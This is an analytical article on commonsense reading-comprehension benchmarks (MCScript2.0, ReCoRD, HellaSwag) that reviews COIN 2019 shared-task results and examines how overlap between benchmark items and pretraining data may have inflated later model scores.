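|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSH-SJTU | XLNet | RACE, SWAG | 90.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| IIT-KGP | XLNet and BERT | RACE, MCScript | 90.5 | 89.4 | 93.1 |
| BLCU-NLP | BERT | RACE, ReCoRD, MCScript | 84.2 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| JDA | BERT | ConceptNet, ATOMIC, WebChild | 80.7 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
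| KARNA | BERT | ConceptNet, RACE | 73.3 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| TriAN (baseline) | None | ConceptNet | 71.5 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Attentive reader (baseline) | None | None | 65.1 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
| Logistic regression (baseline) | None | None | 60.8 | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| People | | | 97 | | |

The gap between the top two systems, about four questions out of 3,610, is not statistically significant, but all the other gaps between neighbouring entries are. The two teams that used XLNet, a newer alternative to BERT, scored more than six points higher than the three that used BERT alone.

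XLNet's advantage was greatest on the commonsense questions. TriAN scored 4.9 points lower on these than on the whole test, and the three BERT systems scored 3.0 to 3.6 points lower. The difference was 1.1 points for IIT-KGP and only 0.3 for PSH-SJTU. The baselines had done clearly worse on commonsense questions than on text-based ones, but the winning system did almost equally well on both.

### Training on other tests first

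PSH-SJTU was a joint team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the health technology arm of the Chinese company Ping An. In *Pingan Smart Health and SJTU at COIN*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain that XLNet overfitted quickly on MCScript2.0's 14,191 training questions, learning the examples instead of the task. They therefore trained it first on two larger tests: RACE, the English exam questions that Yuanfudao had used in 2018, and SWAG, the questions about what happens next in a video. Between stages they kept the network and discarded only the final layer, which scores the answers.

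They measured the effect of each step on the 2,020 development questions:

| Training before MCScript2.0 | Development accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.09% |
| RACE | 92.46% |
| SWAG | 89.36% |
| RACE, then SWAG | 92.76% |
| Submitted system (RACE, then SWAG, with fewer training steps) | 91.44% |

Training on RACE added 1.4 points, or about 28 questions. Training on SWAG alone lowered the score, which Li and colleagues attribute to its different format, since its items have no passage to read. Adding SWAG after RACE raised the score by 0.3 points. They take this as a sign that SWAG improved the model's commonsense inference, but the gain amounts to six questions. They also had to submit a version that had trained for less time because of a queue for the contest's computers. That version beat plain XLNet by only a third of a point on the development set, so RACE and SWAG contributed very little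 to the winning score.

*IIT-KGP at COIN* (Sharma and Roychowdhury, 2019), the second-placed entry, averaged the answer probabilities from BERT and XLNet. On the development set, BERT scored 84.4%, XLNet 90.6% and the two together 91.0%. Training on RACE had added one point to BERT's score, but the team lacked the computing power to train XLNet on it fully. Two teams working separately got about 91% from XLNet with little or no training on other datasets.

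In *BLCU-NLP at COIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) of Beijing Language and Culture University tried to improve BERT by continuing its pretraining on new passages before training it to answer questions. In this pretraining, the model has to fill in hidden words and judge whether one piece of text follows another. BERT scored 84.8% on the development set without the extra pretraining, 85.9% with the 80,000 news passages from ReCoRD, and 84.9% with RACE's exam passages. Four collections of everyday stories, the kind of text most like the test, each lowered the score by about a point. These collections had only 500 to 3,000 texts each, so the amount of text may have mattered more than its subject.

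Liu and colleagues also added questions from the 2018 MCScript to the training questions. This raised the score by a point in their best setup, and leaving out the "who" and "how" questions raised it by a further 0.6. They suggest that these questions are distributed differently in the two datasets. For "who" questions, a likely reason is that the answer in MCScript was often "the narrator", as the weights in MITRE's logistic regression showed. When Ostermann and colleagues chose what workers should ask about for MCScript2.0, they excluded phrases that referred to the narrator, so a model that had learned to favor that answer would have had to unlearn it.

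The final BLCU-NLP system scored 86.6% on the development set and 84.2% on the test set. The team had picked it as the best of fifteen variants on the development set, and picking a system that way tends to make its development score a little too high.

### Results on the news stories

PSH-SJTU was the only team to enter task 2. The other rows in this table are baselines that the organisers ran or collected:

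| System | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| PSH-SJTU | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| KT-NET | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| BERT-Large | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| SAN | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| DocQA | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| Random choice of a name | 18.6 | 19.1 |

These figures are inconsistent with those in the ReCoRD paper. Zhang and colleagues reported 39.8% exact match for SAN on the test set, ten points lower than the figure here, and the contest report does not explain the difference. The DocQA row has the same scores as DocQA with ELMo in the earlier paper, where DocQA without ELMo scored 38.5%.

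The winning system was again XLNet, which Li and colleagues trained to mark where the answer begins and ends in the passage. By itself it scored 81.5% exact match on the test set. A few hand-written rules for checking answers raised that by 1.6 points without adding any knowledge of the world. The rules rejected any answer that was not one of the marked names, picked a name at random if no valid answer remained, and repaired names that formed part of a hyphenated word.

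KT-NET, which combines BERT with facts selected from knowledge bases, beat BERT-Large by 5.4 points. That margin probably overstates how much the knowledge bases helped. On the development set, the organisers' BERT-Large scored 66.1%, but Li and colleagues' own version of the same model scored 69.8%. KT-NET scored 71.6% on that set, 5.5 points above the organisers' version and 1.8 above Li and colleagues'.

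### Knowledge graphs and pretraining

The two teams that used knowledge graphs in task 1 came last, but both reported that the graphs had helped. Jeff Da, who entered alone as JDA, combined BERT's word representations with facts from ConceptNet, from ATOMIC, a set of if-then rules about events and people's reactions, and from WebChild, a collection of object properties gathered from the web. His system scored higher than BERT alone, and ConceptNet was the most useful of the three sources.

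Jain and Singh (2019) reported a much larger benefit in *KARNA at COIN Shared Task 1*. Like TriAN, their system looked up ConceptNet's links between the words of a story or question and those of an answer. It then wrote each link as a phrase, such as "A is used for B", and added it to the story given to BERT. Its development score was 74.1% without these phrases and 83.6% with them.

The system's score fell to 73.3% on the test set. Jain and Singh explain that they had extracted only the part of ConceptNet that matched the training and development data, so the phrases were largely missing for the test stories. Their submitted system also left out the question and kept only ConceptNet's links between the question's words and the answer's. Where those links were missing, the model had little more than the story and the two answers, so this score may be the closest thing to a partial-input baseline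 for MCScript2.0.

The 9.5-point gain on the development set is also doubtful. KARNA used the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT. Liu and colleagues scored 84.8% with the larger version and only 3.4 points less with the smaller one, so the smaller one should reach about 81% without any knowledge graph. Much of the gain that Jain and Singh credited to ConceptNet may have made up for a weak baseline.

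ConceptNet suits this dataset unusually well. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, which collected everyday facts from the general public, and some of the scenarios in the MCScript tests come from the same project. ConceptNet is therefore likely to contain facts about the activities in the stories. In *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, presented at the same workshop, Ma, Francis and colleagues (2019) found that this kind of match largely determines whether a knowledge graph helps.

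CommonsenseQA, one of the tests Ma and colleagues used, is an extreme case of overlap with ConceptNet because its questions were written from ConceptNet entries. One question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the answer is a bank. ConceptNet links "revolving door" to "bank" and "bank" to "security", and they could recover these entries. The overlap with MCScript2.0 is looser, since it concerns the choice of activities and not the questions. Even so, a gain from ConceptNet on these stories is weak evidence of its value for other texts.

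Task 2 provides the only direct comparison of a knowledge graph's effect on BERT and XLNet. Li and colleagues added WordNet, a database of relations between English word meanings, to each model in three ways. Exact match on the development set rose from 69.8% to between 70.4% and 71.1% with BERT, but fell from 80.6% to between 80.2% and 80.3% with XLNet. They concluded that WordNet helps BERT and hurts XLNet, and the organisers inferred that XLNet had already acquired some of the word knowledge that WordNet would supply.

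That inference is plausible, but XLNet lost at most half a point, and Li and colleagues ran each version only once and warn that chance may have affected the results. It is safer to say that WordNet did not help XLNet. The ranking in task 1 does not settle whether knowledge graphs are worth adding, either. Sharma and Roychowdhury point out that none of the top three teams used one, but the ranking also follows the strength of the pretrained models, and no team entered XLNet with ConceptNet.

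Later work showed how much a score on MCScript2.0 could rise without any new knowledge. Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Commonsense Inference*, used RoBERTa and no data beyond the task's own questions. With ordinary fine-tuning it scored 88.8% on the test set. They then changed the training objective to

min over θ of E[ max over δ₁ of l(f(x + δ₁), y) + max over δ₂ of l(f(x + δ₂), f(x)) ]

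Here x is an item with its words converted to numbers, f(x) is the network's prediction, y is the correct answer, l is the penalty for a mismatch, and θ is the network's weights. For each item, the method looks for the small change δ to the numbers that most disrupts the prediction. The left-hand term trains the network to give the correct answer despite the change, and the right-hand term trains it to keep its prediction steady. This discourages overfitting, because small changes to memorised examples can easily disrupt a network's predictions.

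The new objective raised RoBERTa's score to 92.5% overall and from 87.0% to 91.6% on the commonsense questions. The method supplied no facts about everyday activities, so some of the model's errors on these questions came from how it was fine-tuned rather than from missing knowledge. Some of the gains that teams attributed to knowledge graphs may also have come from changes in fine-tuning.

### The order of events

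Ostermann and colleagues inspected the questions that the winning system got wrong and found many commonsense "when" questions about the usual order of events. They also describe "when" questions as the hardest type for all the systems. The scores by question type, in percent, support this only in part:

| | What | When | Where | Who | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSH-SJTU | 91.8 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 89.0 |
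| IIT-KGP | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| BLCU-NLP | 87.4 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| JDA | 84.4 | 77.7 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| KARNA | 75.5 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 78.8 |

"When" questions were the hardest for BLCU-NLP and KARNA, but "where" questions were harder for JDA and about as hard as "when" questions for the top two. PSH-SJTU scored 24 points higher than TriAN on "when" questions, a bigger improvement than on any other type. "When" is also the second most common type in the dataset, and most of these questions need script knowledge. Many of the winner's errors would be on "when" questions even if they were no harder than the others, and the organisers give no counts. The order of events was still a slight weakness.

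### Scenarios missing from the training set

The scores on the five held-out scenarios changed more than any others between the two contests. In 2018, every system scored three to nine points lower on scenarios missing from its training set. In 2019, the three baselines lost three to six points, but the BERT systems lost about one point or less, and the two XLNet systems did better on the held-out scenarios than on the test as a whole. Ostermann and colleagues write that all the models did better on the held-out scenarios, but their own table contradicts this.

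The higher scores of the top two may be partly luck. Five scenarios out of 200 should come to about 500 questions, so each score has a margin of error of two to three points. PSH-SJTU's lead of 0.9 points is well within that margin, and IIT-KGP's 2.6 points is near its edge. The lack of a drop is better established because all five entries show it. The baselines did worse on the held-out questions, so those questions were not simply easier.

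The organisers concluded that the models generalise well from the training material. That would mean fine-tuning taught them how to answer questions about everyday stories, whatever the activity. Another explanation is that none of the activities was new to them. Sharma and Roychowdhury report that BERT was pretrained on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia, roughly 8,000 times the 400,000 or so words in MCScript2.0's training stories. Many books describe people baking, travelling and shopping. Some held-out scenarios may also have closely resembled ones in the training set, because the dataset's builders added scenarios similar to existing ones.

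Both explanations could be true, and the contest cannot separate them. A model could have learned what usually happens on a camping trip from its pretraining and how to use that knowledge from the training questions. Withholding five ordinary activities from the training set tests only whether a model depends on that set. Testing how far the skill extends would require activities that people rarely write about, or stories in which events depart from their usual course.

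### What the organisers meant by redundancy

Ostermann and colleagues considered commonsense inference unsolved. They pointed to the gap of seven or eight points between the best system and people, and to HellaSwag, a test built to be hard for transformers. They called for tests that are harder to pass by relying on redundancy in the training data or pretraining on similar domains, and for texts that require knowledge systems can't get from repetition in large collections.

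MCScript was so easy because the same questions and standard answers recurred within its training set. The 2019 entries passed the check of held-out scenarios, which is a good test for reliance on repetition tied to particular activities, but not for habits that apply to every activity, such as choosing the shorter of two durations.

Pretrained models can learn to use superficial word cues without depending on them. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (*Proceedings of the First Workshop on Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing*, 2019) studied this with COPA, a two-choice test about causes and effects. Some words in COPA occur more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and BERT exploited them. But when the researchers balanced the answers so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as before, and RoBERTa did not seem to rely on the words. Nobody ran the same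 check on the COIN entries.

Pretraining on the same kind of text is less clearly a flaw. People also acquire script knowledge through repetition, by going to restaurants and hearing about other people's meals. A model that learns from thousands of descriptions of baking that batter is mixed before it goes in the oven has learned something true and useful. The organisers' objection makes most sense as a criticism of the questions, which a system can often answer by choosing what is typical without using the particular story.

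Training on the test text would undermine a system's score in a way that general knowledge does not. Hiding the test questions protected the contest against the most obvious form of this contamination. But MCScript2.0 reuses the stories from MCScript with some sentences deleted, and the complete stories had been public since 2018. IIT-KGP and BLCU-NLP both trained on MCScript. Unless the organisers kept the 2018 training stories out of the new test set, these two systems had trained on the complete versions of perhaps a third of the test stories.

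Two results suggest that this mattered little. PSH-SJTU came first without training on MCScript. And when Liu and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on the complete MCScript stories, its development score fell from 84.8% to 83.6%, even though those stories probably included some from the development set. The organisers do not report separate scores for the old and new stories, which would have settled the question.

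ReCoRD is more exposed to contamination than MCScript2.0, because the news articles that contain its missing names were already on the web.

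## ReCoRD and its overlap with pretraining data

The best system at the COIN workshop in November 2019 scored 83.1% on ReCoRD, eight points below people. A month earlier, Google researchers had published a ReCoRD score above the human one as part of their results on SuperGLUE, a collection of tests that had included ReCoRD since May. By the end of 2022, the best ReCoRD score was about 96%.

The models behind these later scores were trained on very large collections of web text, which may have included the queries with the names still in them. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, reports possible overlaps for 61% of the development queries, and the share was 98.6% for a later Google model. It is much harder to tell how much this overlap raised the scores.

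### ReCoRD in SuperGLUE

GLUE, the older set of nine language tasks, had become too easy by July 2019, when the best system averaged 88.4 and people 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, replaced it with eight harder tests. They invited proposals from other researchers, received about 30, tried the suitable ones on BERT and on people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. ReCoRD, one of the eight that remained, has 101,000 training examples, while the other seven each have fewer than 10,000.

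SuperGLUE averages a system's F1 and exact match on ReCoRD, and the result makes up one eighth of the total score. Wang and colleagues hired workers to measure human performance on most of the other tests, but for ReCoRD they used the 91.3% exact match that Zhang and colleagues had reported, so all later comparisons with people on ReCoRD use that figure.

BERT scored 71.3% exact match. A much simpler baseline scored 32.5% without using the passage or the query. It picks the candidate name that shares the most words with the other candidates, which favours people who appear in the article under several forms of their name. Zhang and colleagues had not tested a partial-input baseline. This one scores 14 points more than a random choice of name, about half the gain that their best model achieved. A model trained on the candidate lists might do better.

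The SuperGLUE rules let teams train on almost any public or private data, but barred them from using the unlabelled test questions to develop their systems. For the task on word meanings, the rules also barred the dictionaries from which the answers came. They had no such restriction on the news articles behind ReCoRD.

### Scores from 2019 to 2022

These are exact match scores in percent. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Record* lists those from T5 onwards, and most of the dates are the paper dates given in OpenCodePapers' *question answering on multirc*.

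| System | Date | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | May 2019 | 71.3 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 93.4 |
| DeBERTa | January 2021 | 94.1 |
| ST-MoE | February 2022 | 95.1 |
| PaLM, fine-tuned | April 2022 | 94.0 |
| Vega v2 | December 2022 | 93.9 |
| Turing NLR v5 | December 2022 | 95.9 |
| People | October 2018 | 91.3 |

T5 appears to have been the first model to pass the human score, by 2.1 points, or about 210 of the 10,000 test queries. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, describes the margin as large and suggests that the scoring method may favour machines. That is unlikely for ReCoRD, because people chose from the same marked names and any mention of the right person or thing counted as correct. A low human score is a more likely explanation, since the workers were poorly paid and some of the queries are ambiguous.

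Machines passed people on SuperGLUE as a whole more than a year later. In January 2021, a DeBERTa system built by Microsoft averaged 90.3, against 89.8 for people. Microsoft called this an important milestone but wrote that the model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence" in language understanding.

The highest and most recent ReCoRD score in the table is 95.9%, from December 2022. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, reports that active competition on SuperGLUE ended that year. CodeSOTA is not a strong source, and some results came later. For example, OpenCodePapers lists a May 2023 score for Google's PaLM 2 on MultiRC, another SuperGLUE reading test. Still, developers seem to have moved on from SuperGLUE, so ReCoRD scores provide little information about current models.

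### Why a model may have seen the answer

A language model such as GPT-3 learns by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. If its training data included the CNN article about the Led Zeppelin lawsuit, then during training it had to predict "Taurus" from the opening paragraphs and the words "sound almost identical to significant portions of". In the ReCoRD item, the model must supply the same word, given the same opening paragraphs and sentence.

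Overlap with pretraining data is a bigger problem for ReCoRD than for most reading tests, because the source article contains the passage, the query and the answer. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, but crowd workers wrote its questions, so a model pretrained on the Wikipedia article has not necessarily seen the questions or their answers marked in the text.

Exposure during pretraining could matter most for queries that the passage cannot settle. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, taken from a story about Australian supermarkets, the head of Wesfarmers suggests that its rival Aldi may not be paying its fair share of tax. The query is about the average corporate tax rate of X, which "in 2013 paid $81.6 million in income tax". The answer is Aldi, but they class the query as ambiguous because a reader cannot tell which company is meant. A model that had learned the article, or Aldi's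 tax figures, could still answer it. They found six ambiguous queries in a sample of 100. A system that answered half of these and all the others correctly would score 97%, so the 95.9% from 2022 doesn't by itself show that a model had seen the answers.

To prevent cheating, Zhang and colleagues drew about 70% of the development and test queries from newly collected articles, so teams could not look up those answers in the older public collection. The articles were still on the web, though, and developers who train on a large copy of the web may include them unintentionally.

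T5 may also have seen some of the older ReCoRD test articles while learning to summarise. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, one of its tasks was to summarise stories from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, which is also the source of the other 30% of ReCoRD's development and test queries. The effect of any overlap on T5's score is unknown.

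### From 18% to 90% without training on ReCoRD

The language model that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 17.6%, no better than guessing. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored 90.2% on the development set without worked examples or training on ReCoRD.

GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on ReCoRD's training queries, so it cannot have relied on regularities in them to score highly. The remaining explanations for a high score are inference, knowledge of the people and events in the news, and memory of the articles.

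*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) shows how well ReCoRD suits this kind of model. A Google language model with 137 billion parameters scored 33.8% on Cosmos QA, where guessing gives 25%, with a few worked examples, and 87.6% on ReCoRD with one example. The researchers then trained it to follow written instructions and called the result FLAN, which scored 58.4% on Cosmos QA and 67.8% on ReCoRD without examples. Both tests are supposed to measure commonsense reading, yet the same training raised the score on Cosmos QA and lowered it on ReCoRD.

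Wei and colleagues explain that instructions add little when a task already consists of continuing a text. This accounts for at least some of the difference between the two tests, and memorization of the articles may also contribute.

Among a series of Google models trained on web text, one with about 100 million parameters scored 71.6% on ReCoRD without being shown examples, one with 1.7 billion scored 86.7%, and one with 137 billion scored 90.3%. Larger models generally memorise more, so the gain of only 3.6 points from the last step, an 80-fold increase in size, is some evidence that most of the score did not come from memorised articles. The evidence is weak because the scores were also nearing the ceiling set by ambiguous queries, which left little room for any gain.

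The smallest of these models did about as well as the BERT model in SuperGLUE, which was more than three times its size and had trained on 100,000 ReCoRD queries. The smaller model seems to have learned something useful for ReCoRD from web text that BERT did not learn from its own pretraining text, which was books and Wikipedia. This could be the articles themselves, other news about the same people or the way journalists write.

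### Looking for shared runs of words

GPT-3's developers expected some of their test questions to be in its training data, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how they tried to remove them before training. They searched the data for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a development or test set, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and cut out each match along with 200 characters on either side. However, they left in runs that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

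A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. By the time they found it, training GPT-3 again would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the remaining overlap instead:

1. For each test, choose a run length N between 8 and 13 words, depending on how long the items are. For ReCoRD, N was 13.
2. Mark an item as "dirty" if it shares any run of N words with the training data, and as "clean" if it does not.
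3. Score the model on the clean items alone and compare the result with its score on the whole test.

If the clean score is more than one or two percent lower, Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have memorised some items. They call the method deliberately cautious because a single shared run of words anywhere in an item marks it dirty.

On ReCoRD, 6,110 of the 10,000 development queries were dirty, meaning they were flagged as overlapping with the pretraining data. GPT-3 scored 90.3% on these and 88.2% on the 3,890 clean ones, for an overall score of 89.5%. The 2.1-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so it is probably not due to chance. If the whole difference came from memorised articles, the overlap would have added 1.3 points to the overall score. Brown and colleagues did not single out ReCoRD as a problem, though they put warnings on their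 results for PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks, and the Winograd schemas.

The newly collected articles also gave little protection against overlap with GPT-3's training data. Even if every query from the older collection was dirty, those queries would account for only 30 points of the 61% that were dirty. The other 31 points must come from the new articles, so at least 44% of the queries from those articles had some overlap.

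It is unclear why so many matches survived the filter, since news articles are short and the bug affected long documents. Many websites may have copied the same stories, so that their text matched more than ten documents and the filter did not remove it. Some matches could also come from long pages that collect many articles.

### The figures for FLAN and GLaM

Wei and colleagues repeated the check for FLAN, and Google ran a similar one for GLaM, a model from the same year. Google published how many items in each test overlapped with GLaM's pretraining data, but not the model's scores on the clean items. Only 139 of the 10,000 ReCoRD queries were clean.

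| Model | Pretraining text (tokens) | Dirty queries | Score on all queries | Score on clean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 500 billion | 61.1% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| FLAN | 2.5 trillion | 68.0% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| GLaM | 1.6 trillion | 98.6% | 90.3% | Not reported |

Wei and colleagues give the difference between FLAN's scores on the clean queries and on the whole set as −2.7%. This is a relative change, so on a score of 4.6% it amounts to a drop of about 0.1 point, not 2.7 points.

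The 4.6% score cannot be a fair measure of FLAN. Choosing a name at random scores about 18%, and FLAN scores 67.8% on ReCoRD in the same paper's main results. The check also put FLAN at 23.7% on PIQA and 39.4% on WinoGrande, a test in the style of the Winograd schemas, although guessing scores 50% on both. Wei and colleagues explain that the figures "differ slightly" from their averages over several prompts because the check used a single prompt for each test. But the gap on ReCoRD is 63 points, so something probably went wrong in how the answers were scored.

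The 2.7% is not evidence for or against contamination, because with a score of 4.5% on 3,203 clean queries, chance alone could easily move the result by more than half a point in either direction. It would also be wrong to apply the 2.7% to the main score of 67.8% and conclude that contamination added about two points.

In FLAN's check, 2,320 of the 10,000 queries had a match with the pretraining data in the query itself, not just in the passage. Wei and colleagues marked their ReCoRD result as possibly contaminated, partly because a model that has seen the complete sentence may find it easier to fill the gap.

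Larger training sets do not necessarily contain more of ReCoRD, despite the rise from 61% to 98.6%. FLAN's training set was larger than GLaM's and had fewer matches. The papers may also have counted matches differently, since GLaM's check marked all 1,871 items of the Story Cloze Test as dirty, whereas GPT-3's had marked two. The 98.6% therefore suggests that overlap with ReCoRD can be nearly complete, but it is not an exact measure of how much the overlap has grown.

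### What the overlap check can miss

Many matches between test items and training text don't reveal the answer. In DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, 94% of the items were dirty for GPT-3, but every matching document that Brown and colleagues inspected contained only the passage, not the questions or answers. They also compared the tests with their full collection of training text, although GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the documents from its largest source, so some "dirty" ReCoRD queries may match text that the model never processed.

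Finding a ReCoRD passage in pretraining data is more of a concern than finding a DROP passage, because a web page that includes the opening of an article often includes the rest. Some websites, however, reprint only the first paragraphs or a quotation.

The check can also miss queries that the model has seen. If the search left X unfilled, a 22-word query with X near the middle has fewer than 13 words on either side, so it cannot match even if the full article is in the training data. FLAN's count of 2,320 may be too low for this reason.

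The clean items may also differ from the dirty ones in ways unrelated to memorisation. Widely reported stories are more likely to produce a match, and they tend to be about famous people, who appear more often in other training text. This could make the dirty queries easier even for a model that had not been trained on the articles. Brown and colleagues suspected something similar with PIQA, where GPT-3 scored 89.9% on dirty items and 79.3% on clean ones. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop on the clean items despite having much less capacity to memorise, so they thought the dirty items were probably easier.

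The 2.1-point difference could also understate what the model gained from exposure if the clean ReCoRD queries happened to be easier. Brown and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that it hid a large effect, because the differences were close to zero on so many tests.

### How much exposure is worth

Winograd schemas are a useful comparison because researchers had posted the questions themselves on the web. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the 273 schemas in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored 90.2% on schemas flagged for possible overlap with its training data and 86.2% on the rest, but a four-point gap on so few items could be chance.

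In a broader study, *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020), Ali Emami and colleagues found that models were 3 to 10 points more accurate on items that overlapped with their pretraining text. GPT-3's 2.1-point gap on ReCoRD is just below that range. Both gaps are too small to explain most of a high score but large enough to change the order of leading models, which are often less than a point apart on ReCoRD.

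A model does not necessarily retain a text it was trained on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues added test questions to the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, repeating some questions up to 144 times. When the models were trained on about the amount of text usually recommended for their size, even a little contamination raised their scores. With more than five times as much text, the models could forget even questions that had appeared 144 times.

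A single copy of a CNN article, processed early in a long training run, may therefore have had little effect on a model's ReCoRD score. Stories that many websites copied are more likely to have affected it, as are texts that the model processed late in training or during fine-tuning.

Searching web-scale text for test questions is much easier now than in 2020. Hao Xu and colleagues built the search tool Infini-gram mini (2025) and keep a public bulletin of how much of various benchmarks appears in large web collections. The tool looks for exact text, so, like the GPT-3 check, it misses reworded questions.

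Soft contamination is contamination by text that has the same meaning as a test item but different wording. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4, a far stronger model, on several well-known tests. A search for shared runs of words did not detect the reworded questions.

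ReCoRD is unusually vulnerable to soft contamination because its queries are about real events. Many news outlets reported the Led Zeppelin lawsuit, so a model could have learned from another outlet's report that the disputed song was "Taurus" without seeing any of the CNN article. The query would count as clean even though the model was recalling the answer rather than inferring it from the passage.

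Recalling a news story from pretraining is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. A person who remembered the lawsuit could also answer without reading the passage, and that would not be cheating. But such recall is a problem for a test of commonsense inference, because the score would then partly measure knowledge of the news. A more direct check would be to build new queries in the same way from articles published after a model's training data was collected. This should be feasible because ReCoRD was generated mostly by software, although people would again have to remove unanswerable queries.

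### MCScript2.0

The checks of GPT-3, FLAN and GLaM for overlap with pretraining data did not cover MCScript2.0 or Cosmos QA, although Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on Cosmos QA. There seems to be no published analysis of this overlap for MCScript2.0.

MCScript2.0 is less likely than ReCoRD to overlap with pretraining data. Crowd workers wrote its stories, questions and answers for research, so this material could be in a model's training data only if that data included the datasets or copies of them. The COIN entrants used models that appeared before or around the release of MCScript2.0 in June 2019, so their pretraining text is very unlikely to have included its questions, though it could have included the older MCScript stories.

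This is no longer true of models trained on recent web text, which could include both datasets. Searching for shared runs of words would not be enough to measure the effect, because a match with a shortened story would only show that the training data contains text the test already gives the reader. Researchers would also need to search for the deleted sentence, which they could find in the original version of stories reused from MCScript.

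Soft contamination is less of a problem here, because the test is meant to measure script knowledge, which models learn from ordinary descriptions of an activity. A model should not be able to recall a particular narrator's deleted sentence, but nobody has tested whether any current model can.

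## HellaSwag: a harder test and a later check on its validity

In their report on the November 2019 COIN contest, Ostermann and colleagues cited HellaSwag as evidence that researchers can make commonsense tests hard for transformers. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) had reported in May that people answered 95.6% of the test's questions correctly and the best model 47.3%. By the time of the workshop, a newer model had scored 85.2%.

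### Choosing the likeliest ending

HellaSwag is not quite a reading comprehension test, because it has no separate question. Each item consists of a short context and four possible endings, and the machine picks the likeliest. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses an item about a woman who is outside with a bucket and a dog. The dog is running around to avoid a bath. These are the endings:

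- She rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head.
- She uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy.
- She gets the dog wet, and it runs away again.
- She gets into the bathtub with the dog.

The third ending is correct. The dog is still dry and doesn't want a bath, and the woman is outdoors, where there is probably no bathtub. A reader who had not seen the context could still doubt the first two endings, since people don't usually rinse things with soap, and a hose is an odd way to keep a dog from getting soapy.

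As in ReCoRD, the correct answer is what the original text said. A language model wrote the other endings.

### Why BERT did well on SWAG

HellaSwag succeeds SWAG, a 2018 test in the same format whose contexts come from video captions. In one SWAG item, a woman sits at a piano, and the correct ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys. When SWAG came out, people scored 88% and the best models scored below 60%. BERT then scored 86.7%. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) questioned whether high scores on such tests show that a system has common sense.

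To find out what BERT had learned, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested it on altered versions of SWAG:

| What BERT had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words in random order | 60.4% |

BERT kept 81% of its gain over guessing when given only the endings, a larger share than models kept on MCScript when given only the answers. With no context and the words scrambled, it still scored slightly higher than the best earlier model had on intact items. It passed that model's score of 59% after training on 64 examples, but needed about 16,000 to approach the human score.

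Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT was mostly learning to tell human-written endings from machine-written ones. SWAG's builders had used adversarial filtering to prevent this, but their filter models were too weak to detect every difference in style. Even with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, as the filter, accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the small language model that generated SWAG's wrong endings produced text so unlike human writing. When GPT, an early OpenAI model, generated the wrong endings instead, accuracy fell below 30%.

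### Two filters again

For HellaSwag, the researchers took contexts from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They trained GPT on both kinds of text and had it write the wrong endings. In each round of filtering, they trained BERT-Large on 80% of the items and replaced the wrong endings that it easily spotted in the other 20%.

BERT could tell real endings from machine-written ones more easily when the endings were longer. On the WikiHow items, filtering lowered its accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for these items because they were hard for BERT but still long enough for people to notice mistakes. The caption endings averaged 13 tokens, compared with 41 for WikiHow, and after filtering people chose the right one only 60% of the time.

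Crowd workers then judged each real ending alongside five machine-written ones, and the researchers replaced machine-written endings that the workers found realistic. They kept the 25,000 caption items and 45,000 WikiHow items on which workers agreed most. These are the scores in percent before and after the workers' checks:

| | BERT-Large before | BERT-Large after | People before | People after |
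|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | 25.5 | 51.7 | 60 | 94.0 |
| WikiHow | 41.1 | 45.0 | 93.5 | 96.5 |

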